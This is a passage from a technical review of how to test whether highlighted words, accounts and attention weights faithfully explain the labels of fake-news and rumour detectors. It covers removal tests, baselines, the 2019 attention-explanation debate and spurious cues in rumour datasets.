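If a detector relied on the words and accounts in a highlight, deleting them should lower its confidence in the label, and keeping only them should preserve most of that confidence. A removal test measures both changes. The tester must be able to run the detector on edited posts, but doesn't need to know how it works or what a correct explanation would look like. The test has five steps:

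1. Fix the label to explain, usually the one the detector chose, and record its probability for the full item.
2. Choose how many words and accounts to highlight.
3. Remove the highlighted inputs and record the new probability of the same label, even if the detector now prefers another one.
4. Restore the item, remove everything except the highlighted inputs, and record the probability again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of inputs chosen at random, then with inputs chosen by a simple rule.

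The choice of label matters most when the detector is wrong. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) scores a highlight by whether the model still gives the correct label after the removal. Suppose a detector labels an accurate tweet "fake" because of one word, and a highlight marks that word. Removing the word corrects the label, so the highlight gets −1, the worst possible score, even though it marks the cause of the error. Scoring by whether the detector keeps its original label avoids this problem.

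### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual names for the two measurements come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections in which people marked the passages that support each answer. For an item $x$ with predicted label $j$ and highlighted inputs $r$, where $m(\cdot)_j$ is the model's probability for that label:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

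A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score, because the detector loses confidence when the highlight is removed, and a low sufficiency score, because the detector stays confident when given only the highlight. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a score of zero means that the highlight alone is fully sufficient. Either score can be negative if the detector is more confident on the edited input than on the full one.

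The invented detector from the section on scoring words has the logit $z = -1.0 + 1.5b + 0.3s + 0.8A + 0.8B - 0.8AB$ and gives "fake" a probability of 0.832 on the full input. Suppose a highlight marks "breaking" and account A. Removing both leaves "strict" and account B, with a logit of 0.1 and a probability of 0.525, so comprehensiveness is 0.307. Keeping only "breaking" and account A gives a logit of 1.3 and a probability of 0.786, so sufficiency is 0.046. Both are good scores for this detector.

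A highlight on "strict" and account A gets the same two numbers in the opposite places. Removing the pair barely matters (0.046), and keeping only the pair loses most of the evidence (0.307). With four inputs, it's easy to test every possible pair:

| Highlighted pair | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "breaking" and "strict" | 0.382 | 0.142 |
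| "breaking" and one account | 0.307 | 0.046 |
| "strict" and one account | 0.046 | 0.307 |
| Both accounts | 0.142 | 0.382 |
| Average of all six pairs | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The last row gives the expected score of a random pair. The pair of "strict" and account A does worse than a random pair on both measures. A different pair scores best on each measure because the two accounts can substitute for each other.

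Graph-network researchers usually call the first drop fidelity+ and the second fidelity−, but *QGShap* (2025) swaps the symbols, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) defines fidelity for its CT-LRP results as the share of threads whose predicted label changes, so its scores are not average drops in probability. Anyone who publishes such a score should describe in words what they removed and what they measured.

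### Size and baselines

Longer highlights tend to score better on both measures, so scores are comparable only between highlights of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues set the size to the average length of the passages people marked in each collection. They also report an average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which suits long articles better than tweets. On an eighteen-word tweet, those shares round up to 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 words. If a platform shows people three words and three accounts, the tester should test highlights of that size.

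Even the number of words the test removes can be ambiguous. Chin and Lee define a sparsity of 0.8 as highlighting 20% of the words, but they describe the test at that setting as removing words until 20% remain, which would remove 80%.

DeYoung and colleagues' results for LIME and random highlights show that the scores also need a baseline. Each result is an average over the five sizes, and the random scores are also averaged over ten runs.

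| Collection | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (claims checked against source texts) | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of short sentences) | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trial reports) | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

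A sufficiency score, where lower is better, has to be compared with the score for random words on the same dataset. Random words score 0.122 on FEVER, while 0.389 on e-SNLI is better than random. Gradient scores on FEVER were slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.059) and slightly worse on sufficiency (0.136). On the medical reports, the model performed badly and its output hardly changed whichever words were removed, so no choice of highlights could have scored well on comprehensiveness.

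Random baselines are just as necessary for graphs. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested gradient-based link scores for eight methods on eight datasets, and the scores consistently beat random link removal for only a few of the methods. Chin and Lee list no random baseline for CT-LRP.

A method could beat random inputs just by picking nouns over "in" and "the", so simple rules make a better comparison. For words, the tester could take the rarest ones or the first few in the post. For accounts, the earliest retweeters are the obvious choice, since Lu and Li advise people to look at them first. A platform has little reason to run an elaborate method that does no better than picking the first three retweeters.

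Comparing scores between two detectors is riskier, since their outputs may be on different scales. Suppose a confident detector gives an item a logit of 6, and removing "breaking" lowers it by 1.5, the same amount as in the invented detector. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.989, so comprehensiveness is 0.009 instead of 0.307. Also reporting the change in the logit would show that removing the word had the same effect on both detectors.

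### Inputs unlike anything in training

A tweet cut down to "breaking strict" resembles nothing in the training data, but the detector will still label it. If it labels every short fragment "fake", any highlight will look sufficient on a post labelled "fake" and insufficient on one labelled "true", whichever words it marks. Reporting the two labels separately, each with its own random baseline, exposes this problem. Comprehensiveness can also be distorted, as leave-one-out scores are, because deleting words can leave text unlike the training data.

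*F-Fidelity*, by Zheng and colleagues, measured how badly this distorts the results. They replaced growing shares of good explanations with random noise, so they knew the correct ranking. On one set of images, the plain removal score ranked the explanations almost in reverse, with a correlation of 0.81 when a perfect measure would have scored −1. On two text collections, one of film reviews and one of yes-or-no questions, the plain scores recovered the ranking almost perfectly. This is encouraging for word highlights, but the noise rose in steps of 20 percentage points, and it is harder to separate two decent methods.

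This test is more problematic for graphs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues ran a similar experiment in an earlier paper, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), using four datasets with known explanations and two types of network. They gradually corrupted the correct set of links and checked whether the score fell as the explanation got worse. Plain fidelity+ moved in the wrong direction in four of the eight combinations of dataset and network type.

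Their remedy is to remove only a random part of the highlight at a time, so that the edited graph stays close to a normal one. Writing $E_k$ for a random 10% of the highlighted links in draw $k$, the robust version of comprehensiveness averages over 50 draws:

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha,+} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\big[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_k)_y\big]$$

The robust version of sufficiency keeps the whole highlight and a random 90% of the other links. In seven of the eight combinations, the robust scores tracked the quality of the explanation almost perfectly. In the eighth, both the robust and the plain scores failed completely. The researchers suspect that the network generalised poorly on that task. They acknowledge that their method still gives the best scores to an explanation that includes the entire graph, so testers have to compare explanations of the same size here too.

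Removing a random 10% of highlighted items doesn't suit the short lists that people see. If each of five highlighted links has a 10% chance of removal, 59% of the draws will remove nothing. For five accounts, it's simpler to remove each possible pair in turn, which takes only ten runs.

The other remedies train a model on incomplete inputs. *F-Fidelity* fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, then uses partial removal, never removing more than was missing in training. An older method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the highlighted parts of each input from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. However, the positions of the gaps can reveal the label. If a method tends to highlight the first word of fake posts and the last word of true ones, the new model can use the gap's position to stay accurate, which makes the highlights look unimportant.

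| Remedy | Extra cost | Model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Partial removal | 50 runs per score instead of one | The detector |
| *F-Fidelity* | One round of fine-tuning, plus repeated runs | A fine-tuned copy |
| ROAR | A new training run for each explanation method and each amount removed | A new model each time |
| Masked words in the detector's own training | A change to training before release | The detector |

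The last column matters in an audit because a fine-tuned copy may rely on different words from the detector that labelled the posts. A good score on the copy is therefore only indirect evidence about the original. Training the detector itself on masked text avoids this problem, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports that doing so did not reduce performance on 16 datasets.

Partial removal keeps the original detector but needs many runs. Scoring one highlight and ten random ones on both measures takes 22 runs per item with the plain test, and 1,100 with partial removal at 50 draws each. A thousand items would then need 1.1 million runs, which is practical for a small graph network but takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

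Before doing any of this, a team can hide increasing numbers of random words and accounts and see how quickly the detector's accuracy falls. Zheng and colleagues recommend this check in *F-Fidelity*, and prefer the plain measures for models that stay accurate when inputs are missing.

### Redundant evidence

In the invented detector, account B can substitute for account A, so highlighting A along with "breaking" adds nothing to comprehensiveness. It does improve sufficiency, raising the probability from 0.622 when only "breaking" is kept to 0.786 when account A is kept too.

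If an account raises the probability when kept but doesn't lower it when removed, it is probably redundant because something else in the input can take its place. The tester can then remove similar accounts together, using a similarity rule fixed before the test. Removing both accounts and the word "breaking" lowers the probability by 0.500, compared with an average of 0.368 for sets of three inputs.

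Redundancy also helps explain why different removal tests can disagree. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes ten removal measures and notes that such measures often conflict. It proves that one set of scores would be the best on all ten, provided that some set fits every possible collection of removals at least as well as any other set. No such set exists for the invented detector. If the collection consists of removing A alone and removing both A and B, the scores that fit best give A zero and B all the credit, but if it consists of removing B alone and removing both, the best scores are the reverse. A tester can therefore make a mediocre highlight look good by trying several measures and publishing the most flattering one.

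### The choice of replacement

A detector may react to whatever replaces a removed word. Suppose the invented detector adds 0.4 to the logit for each mask token, as a weak sign of fakery. Masking "breaking" now lowers the probability by 0.210 instead of 0.307. Masking "strict" raises it by 0.014, so a word that supported the label appears to count against it.

Running the test with two or three replacements, such as a mask token, deletion and a likely substitute word, shows whether the result depends on the choice, though it doubles or triples the number of runs. At least one replacement should differ from the one the explanation method used to compute its scores. Using only that same replacement may give the method an advantage, as may have happened with integrated gradients in the comparison by Siwek and colleagues.

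A removed account also needs a replacement. Deleting the fifth retweeter from GCAN's list moves every later account up one place, which changes the input to its recurrent layer and the contents of its three-account windows. Putting an average profile in fifth place keeps the other accounts where they were. A profile borrowed from a random account in another story would be more realistic, since an average profile may have features that no real account could have, such as being 30% verified.

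### When a graph falls apart

Deleting a reply can also remove everything below it, which makes the random baseline unfair. Deleting a highlighted reply with 30 further replies underneath removes 31 posts, while a randomly chosen post is often at the end of a branch, so deleting it removes only one. Deleting the highlighted reply would then change the detector's output more even if the detector only counted posts. To avoid this, testers can draw random posts that have about as many replies below them, or leave every post in place and blank out only the text of the selected ones.

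The sufficiency test has a related problem because five highlighted accounts from different branches may have no links to one another. Keeping only those accounts then leaves a graph in which no messages pass. Also keeping the source post and the paths that lead to the accounts makes the input more natural, but the result then partly reflects those paths.

A tester can remove a single link in two ways, and the results can differ. In the four-post averaging example from the previous section, cutting the link between the source S and reply B raised the score for "fake" from 2.125 to 2.25. If the tester instead keeps the link but sets the messages it carries to zero, S averages 0, 6 and 0 instead of 0, 6 and 3, and the score falls to 1.875. The link counts against the "fake" label in the first test and for it in the second, because S divides by two when the link is cut and by three when the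 link carries zeros.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two kinds of removal agree in networks that simply add up messages. They can disagree in networks that average messages, scale them by the number of links or weight them by attention. Most graph networks in rumour detectors use one of these three methods. BiGCN, for example, scales messages by the number of links.

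Di Mauro and colleagues then used a version of integrated gradients to compute link scores for each kind of removal, and tested each set of scores both ways on molecules, online discussions and artificial graphs. In nine of the 11 combinations of network and dataset where the two kinds could differ and the test was informative, each set did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. A method can therefore score better in a comparison because it matches the test. The researchers don't consider either kind the correct one. Cutting the link is suited to asking what the detector would have done if B had never replied to S, while silencing it is suited to asking what passed between the two posts.

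Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph also often produced only weakly correlated rankings. A removal test on one run is therefore weak evidence of how good the highlights from the next run would be, so the tester should include several restarts.

### Words and accounts on different scales

A display that ranks words and accounts in one list needs comparable scores for both, which attention weights don't provide. In GCAN, the weights over words and the weights over accounts each sum to one. With 18 words and 40 accounts, the average word gets 0.056 and the average account gets 0.025. Sorting them together would fill the top of the list with words, even if the accounts had determined the label.

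Attribution scores for words and accounts are closer to a common scale when they come from a single calculation, but "absent" still means something different for each. Removing a word might mean replacing it with a mask token, while removing an account might mean giving it an average profile. If the average profile is close to the real one, the account will get a low score however much the detector relies on profiles.

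It's safer to run three tests, removing only the highlighted words, only the highlighted accounts, and then both. Each test needs a baseline that removes the same number and kind of items at random. This takes three times as many runs, but it prevents the effect of the words from being credited to the accounts, or the reverse. In the invented detector, removing "breaking" and account A together gives 0.307, against 0.205 for a random pair, so both highlights seem correct. Removing them separately gives 0.307 for "breaking" and zero for account A.

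### Randomising the detector's weights

Another check, which takes little computation, replaces the detector's trained weights with random numbers instead of removing words or accounts. The tester then recomputes the highlights for the same posts and labels and compares them with the originals. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything the detector learned is in its weights, so highlights that reflect what it learned should change when the weights do.

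If a method still picks "breaking" and "strict" after the randomisation, it must be responding to something in the post itself, such as rare words or their position. Account highlights can fail in a similar way if a method always favours the accounts with the most links. The resulting list might show which accounts are central in the network but nothing about the detector.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If each highlight marks three words out of eighteen, two unrelated highlights will share half a word on average. The tester should therefore repeat the check with several sets of random weights and on a few hundred posts. Randomising one layer at a time, starting from the output, also helps because it can reveal a method that ignores the later layers.

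Passing is only a minimum requirement. A method that assigned new random scores every time would pass, since its highlights would change too. It would fail the removal test, because its highlights would do no better than the random baseline.

### What an audit report should state

Di Mauro and colleagues ask researchers to report the kind of removal, the output they measured, the label they tracked and the unit they removed. For a detector that reads posts and spreading accounts, a useful report would include somewhat more:

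- the version of the detector, the explanation method with its settings, and how the tester chose the posts
- the label explained, with separate results for each label and for correct and wrong predictions
- the number of words and accounts removed, and what replaced them
- whether the tester deleted accounts and links or only silenced them, and how many other posts disappeared as a result
- comprehensiveness and sufficiency in words and numbers, in both probabilities and logits
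- the scores of random highlights and of a simple rule, with the number of random draws and a margin of error for the difference
- separate results for words, for accounts and for both together, and for any groups of similar accounts
- the detector's accuracy when random inputs are missing
- the overlap between the original highlights and those from randomised weights.

An average can hide that a method works on some posts and fails on others, so the report should also give the share of posts on which the highlight beat the random baseline.

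The entry for a single disputed post can be short. For the invented detector, it might read: "The detector labelled this post 'fake' with a probability of 0.832. Deleting 'breaking' lowers the probability by 0.307, compared with 0.177 for an average word. Deleting account A changes nothing. Deleting accounts A and B together lowers it by 0.142." A moderator reading this would know that the word mattered and that neither account was needed for the label.

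## Whether attention weights can serve as explanations

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain a text classifier's predictions. Most of their models used recurrent layers, which transformers have since largely replaced. dEFEND and GCAN also use attention on top of recurrent layers, so the 2019 dispute applies to them more directly than to most detectors built today.

### Different weights, same prediction

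Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, assume that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should give a different prediction. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and compare pairs of sentences. In most of these models, a recurrent layer read the text in both directions before an attention layer combined its states into one vector.

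"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out deletion, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. On single sentences from film reviews, τ with gradients was about 0.4, so the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order about 70% of the time. Agreement was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, when a simpler encoder processed each word separately.

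Gradients and leave-one-out have faults too, and Jain and Wallace don't treat either as the truth. But on nearly every dataset, those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with them. They also acknowledge that attention might do better on the top few words, the only ones a highlight shows.

To check the second property, they kept the model's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even when one word had most of the attention. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the weights they found were almost as different as two sets can be. In one negative film review, the model put its attention on "waste" and its output was 0.01. The output was still 0.01 when the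 attention was moved to "was".

A small invented detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives "breaking", "strict" and "city" the attention weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and each word's state contributes a fixed amount to the logit before weighting:

| Contributions of the three states | Probability of "fake" | Probability with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
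| 3.5, −1.0, −1.0 | 0.882 | 0.355 |

The highlight looks the same in both rows, but the weights matter only in the second. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent layers produce something like the first row, because each state can carry information from the whole text. Their clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the attention on positive cases changed the prediction.

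### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the states that enter the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers processed the words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings.

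Serrano and Smith first compared removing the highest attention weight with removing a random one, in models whose last attention layer usually weighs ten or fewer sentences. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In another 7.6% to 12.2%, only removing the highest weight changed it. Texts where only removing the random weight changed it were much rarer. The top sentence therefore matters more than a random one, but the model usually reaches the same decision without it. They think this is partly because several sentences often support the same answer.

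They then removed weights, starting from the top of the ranking, until the decision changed. If attention ranked importance well, no other ranking should regularly change the decision with fewer removals. Yet in every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention beat a random order in many cases. It also did about as well as gradients, or better, in models with no encoder to mix information between words.

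These results are about states, so they can't show that a *word* is unimportant. In the first row of the table above, setting the weight of "breaking" to zero changes the probability only from 0.882 to 0.885. But the other two states might contribute around 2 only because the recurrent layer passed on information from "breaking". If each would contribute −0.5 without that information, deleting the word from the tweet would lower the probability to 0.378. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) therefore removes the word itself when testing attention scores.

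### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the weak correlations but reject two assumptions behind the experiments with altered weights. The first is that researchers can change the weights independently of the model that computes them. Training fits the attention layer and the other layers to one another, so weights found separately for each text may be ones that no trained model would produce. The second is that a good explanation must be the only one. They point out that a model with two labels reduces perhaps 179 weights to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result.

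"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The first sets all the attention weights equal and retrains the model, since attention can't explain much if the model doesn't need it. The second retrains the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. They varied surprisingly little on film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights found for those patients are less remarkable.

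The third test gives the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights mark useful words, this network should do better with them than with equal weights. For the fourth, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. These are the F1 scores:

| Task | Original model | Original model, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, second model's weights |
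|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

Giving every word equal attention weight lowered scores by less than one point on two news-topic tasks, so the researchers dropped those tasks as poor tests of attention. They kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case.

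The second model often succeeded. On whole film reviews, one version had very different attention weights and still scored 0.905. But its weights were poor guides for the simple network, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that ordinary training finds something meaningful. That conclusion is reasonable for the task as a whole, but the result is weaker evidence about any single prediction, because a list of words that usually signal a good or bad review would also help the simple network, whatever the original model had used.

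The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace argue against assuming that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output, and Serrano and Smith argue against assuming that the weights rank importance even inside the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't think an explanation has to be unique, but agree that people looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights should be cautious. None of the three papers supports showing the top words as *the* reason for a label without a further test.

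*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to make attention usable as an explanation by keeping only a version of the weights that the model's output determines uniquely. This answers the objection about alternative weights, but the remaining non-zero weights tend to be nearly equal. A highlight based on them could show which words contributed to the output but could hardly rank them.

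### Following attention through a graph

In a graph attention network, every account or post attends to its neighbours in each layer, so one link has several weights. Designers usually average these weights over the layers, but they may also show only those from the last layer, as *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Claim-Guided Hierarchical Graph Attention Networks* (2021) does in a heatmap of replies to a false rumour.

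Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that these methods ignore how a message reaches the output. Their method, GATT, finds every path from a link to the node that the network is classifying, multiplies the weights along each path, and adds up the results. With two layers, the score of the link from $i$ to $j$ for a target node $v$ is

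$$\phi_{i \to j} = a^{(2)}_{j \to v}\,a^{(1)}_{i \to j} + [\,j = v\,]\;a^{(2)}_{i \to v}$$

where $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the weights in the first and second layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the link ends at the target and 0 otherwise. In an example from the paper, a link into the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the target gives its own vector a weight of 0.25 in the second. GATT scores the link $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.475$.

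Suppose a more distant link has a weight of 0.9 in both layers, but its messages can reach the target only through a neighbour whose link to the target has a weight of 0.25. Its average is 0.9, above the first link's 0.575, but its GATT score is only 0.225. Averaging would therefore highlight this link even though little of its message reaches the target.

Shin and colleagues reset one link's attention score at a time and measured how far the network's confidence fell. In a two-layer network of the original type (GAT), tested on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, the fall correlated at 0.85 with GATT's scores and 0.18 with the averages. With a later type, GATv2, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.01, and GATT's correlation never exceeded 0.27 on any of the seven real datasets. The claim that attention makes these networks "highly explainable" is therefore convincing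 for GAT but not for GATv2.

The test may be part of the problem. It sets a link's score to zero before softmax. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, a link with a negative score would gain weight instead of losing it. The test also leaves the link in place, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the reply or retweet.

GATT would suit a detector like MVAN, in which Ni and colleagues compute learned attention between each retweeter and its neighbours. Because MVAN labels a whole graph, this would require the version of GATT that Shin and colleagues describe for graph-level predictions. GATT doesn't apply to GCAN, whose link weights come from the similarity of two profiles. GATT's scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a link supported "fake" or "true". Shin and colleagues didn't test GATT on news or rumours.

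### Expert agreement without recoverable circuits

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined transformers that classify news sentences as biased or unbiased, a task close to misinformation detection. The dataset had 2,762 sentences, and experts had marked the words that made the biased ones biased. The researchers trained base and large versions of two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each version normally and again with an extra reward for attending to the marked words.

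Plausibility here is the chance that a word the experts marked scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attention from the last layer scored between 0.470 and 0.575 across the eight models. Multiplying each weight by its gradient raised the range to 0.535–0.687. The extra reward lowered last-layer attention's agreement with the experts in both BERT models and raised it in both RoBERTa models.

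To test faithfulness, Chen and colleagues looked for a small circuit, a few attention heads that could reproduce the model's behaviour. They masked the words the experts had marked, which weakens the evidence of bias, then restored the original activity of up to 30 heads. They measured how much this recovered of the gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences. The normally trained RoBERTa-base agreed best with the experts, at 0.687, but restoring 30 heads recovered almost none of its gap. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern, and overall there was no consistent relationship between plausibility and recovery.

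This is a useful warning against treating expert agreement as evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't test the highlights. Restoring heads shows whether a small part of the network is enough to produce the predictions, and a model that uses many heads could still depend on exactly the highlighted words. Thirty heads are about a fifth of those in a base model but only 8% of those in a large one, so the large models had a harder test. The researchers note that eight models are too few for firm conclusions. They also read the predictions from a separate linear classifier instead of each model's own final layer.

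### Which objections apply to dEFEND and GCAN

The objection that hidden states mix information from several inputs applies to the words in GCAN and the sentences in dEFEND. It applies much less to dEFEND's comments, because the detector encodes each one separately, as in the models where attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients did. Of the two detectors' highlights, dEFEND's list of comments therefore has the best chance of being faithful.

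Equally good alternative weights probably matter a great deal for both detectors, because they assign one of only two labels and their inputs often include dozens of similar accounts or comments. A different list of accounts or comments might have led to the same label, so a display shouldn't present its list as the only reason, although this doesn't make the list wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing weights in isolation is stronger for co-attention, which Jain and Wallace deliberately left out of their experiments. In GCAN, the weights on the accounts depend on the words, so deleting "breaking" could change the label by shifting attention from one account to another. A test that holds the weights fixed would miss this effect. GCAN also uses a plain average over retweeters that bypasses attention, and the models in the 2019 experiments had nothing similar.

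*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) examined attention between two kinds of input in a fake-speech detector, where hand-designed sound measurements attend to 13 layers of a speech model. Like GCAN, the detector also has a plain average that bypasses attention. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and checked whether removing more heavily weighted layers caused more errors. The correlation was 0.62 for replayed recordings and −0.28 for synthetic speech, though with 13 layers the second value is indistinguishable from zero.

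The attention map was almost identical whichever recordings Won sampled, with a correlation of 0.99 between samples. A stable highlight can therefore still be unfaithful. Removing the hand-designed measurements reduced errors on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%, so the map for those recordings described an input that made the detector less accurate. The same could happen with account highlights in a detector that gets most of its accuracy from the text.

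Attention weights sometimes pass tests of faithfulness. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting irregular time series, removes the three most heavily weighted variables and then the three least weighted ones. Removing the bottom three had almost no effect on the model's errors, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This test is easier than comparing the top three with randomly chosen variables, because removing large weights changes the weighted sum more in any case. Still, the result is a good reason to test each model instead of rejecting attention in general.

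### The nearest direct test

No published study seems to have deleted the words, comments or accounts that dEFEND or GCAN highlights and measured the effect on that detector's label. *CMA-R* (Tian, Zhang and Lau, 2024) comes closest. It uses 46 stories from the PHEME collection for which journalists had marked a "turnaround tweet", the one that settled whether the story was true. A story has about 20 source tweets, so picking one at random would find the turnaround tweet about 5% of the time.

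dEFEND's most heavily weighted tweet matched the journalists' choice in 20% or 22% of stories, depending on the training data, and GCAN's matched in 28%. Tian and colleagues had to adapt GCAN for this, since its original design doesn't pick out a tweet as the explanation. The results are well above chance, but they measure agreement with journalists and not what the detectors used.

The study's tests on a third detector, DUCK, provide better evidence about faithfulness. Tian and colleagues masked each source tweet and its replies in turn and picked the one that changed DUCK's output most. In the better-trained version, this tweet matched the journalists' choice in 70% of stories, while the tweet with the most attention matched in 30%. So in at least 18 of the 46 stories, the tweet with the most attention wasn't the one whose masking changed the output most. DUCK uses a graph attention network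 instead of co-attention, so this is strong evidence about DUCK but only a reason for caution about the other two detectors. The researchers didn't remove any accounts.

Papers on later detectors mostly offer evidence that the explanations are plausible. *EMIF* (2024) presents a case study in which the highlighted comments respond to a highlighted phrase in the article. *Fake News Detection through Graph Comment Advanced Learning* (2020) reports better agreement with ClaimBuster's sentence ranking than dEFEND achieves. *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* concludes from plots of its attention weights that they reflect the important parts of the input, but the plots show only how the weights are distributed.

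*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) is the closest text study of attention between two recurrent encoders, and it also measures plausibility. It compared attention weights with the words people highlighted in pairs of sentences and found only a loose relationship.

### A test for a particular detector

A team with access to the detector and its training data could settle the question for its own model in three steps:

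1. Retrain the detector with equal attention weights. If accuracy hardly changes, don't use the weights as explanations. MVAN would be a doubtful case, since its attention mechanisms add little to its accuracy.
2. Run the removal test from the previous section on held-out items, separately for each kind of input. Delete words, comments or accounts from the *input*, so that the detector recomputes all its weights, and also compare the most heavily weighted inputs with the top ones from a gradient-based method.
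3. Repeat the removal test on several retrained copies, to find out whether the result holds beyond one training run.

Deleting each word and account once takes a manageable amount of computation. Lu and Li's Twitter15 test set has about 223 tweets, and a typical tweet has 18 words and 40 accounts, so the full test takes about 13,000 runs of a small network.

If the detector fails, setting attention weights to zero, as Serrano and Smith did, can help diagnose why. If the weights rank the hidden states well but the words badly, the recurrent layer is probably mixing information from different words, and highlighting whole phrases may help. If they rank the states badly too, the team should use another method to choose highlights. If only one of the two kinds of input passes, the display should show only that kind.

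## Using highlights to find what the classifier has wrongly learned

Wu and Hooi found that 80 posts in the Twitter15 collection report the death of the actor Paul Walker. All are labelled "True", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". A detector trained on some of these posts can label the rest correctly from the name alone.

A faithful highlight would then mark "paul walker". A developer who saw that name highlighted in many posts would have good reason to ask how the detector handles a false story about him.

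### How false cues get into rumour collections

The Paul Walker posts result from the way researchers build these collections. They take an event that fact-checkers have already judged, pick keywords from the claim, and search for popular posts containing those keywords. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, posts about an event are labelled with its verdict. Many of the posts are nearly identical, and some are exact copies. Events with more than five such posts account for over 70% of both collections. PHEME's journalists labelled each post separately, but the five largest of its nine events account for 96% of the 973 posts that Wu and Hooi sampled.

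Merging sources adds other cues. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several older collections to balance the classes. In Twitter16, every tweet from Zubiaga and colleagues' collection is labelled "True". The reposts and comments on these tweets span about 185 hours on average, compared with 567 hours for the unverified rumours taken from Snopes. A detector could therefore learn to label a story true because its conversation ends early.

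Wu and Hooi tested such cues by training a simple classifier on two numbers per post: the count of reposts and comments it received, and the hours they spanned. On events absent from the training data, it classified 44.2% of Twitter15 posts and 55.6% of Twitter16 posts correctly. The best of eight published detectors reached 42.8% and 44.3%. On PHEME, which has a single source, the simple classifier's accuracy was only 26.9%, about the same as guessing among four equal classes. These results show that the cue exists in the data, but not that the eight detectors used it. Like the graph-size cue that Karn and Jensen suspected, it wouldn't appear in highlighted words or accounts.

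Labelling errors strengthen the false cues a classifier learns. Snopes had judged a claim about Malaysian Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated the image. The keyword search also found a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photo of the same event, and that tweet inherited the label "False". A classifier that associates "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" with false claims is then scored as correct when it labels this tweet false.

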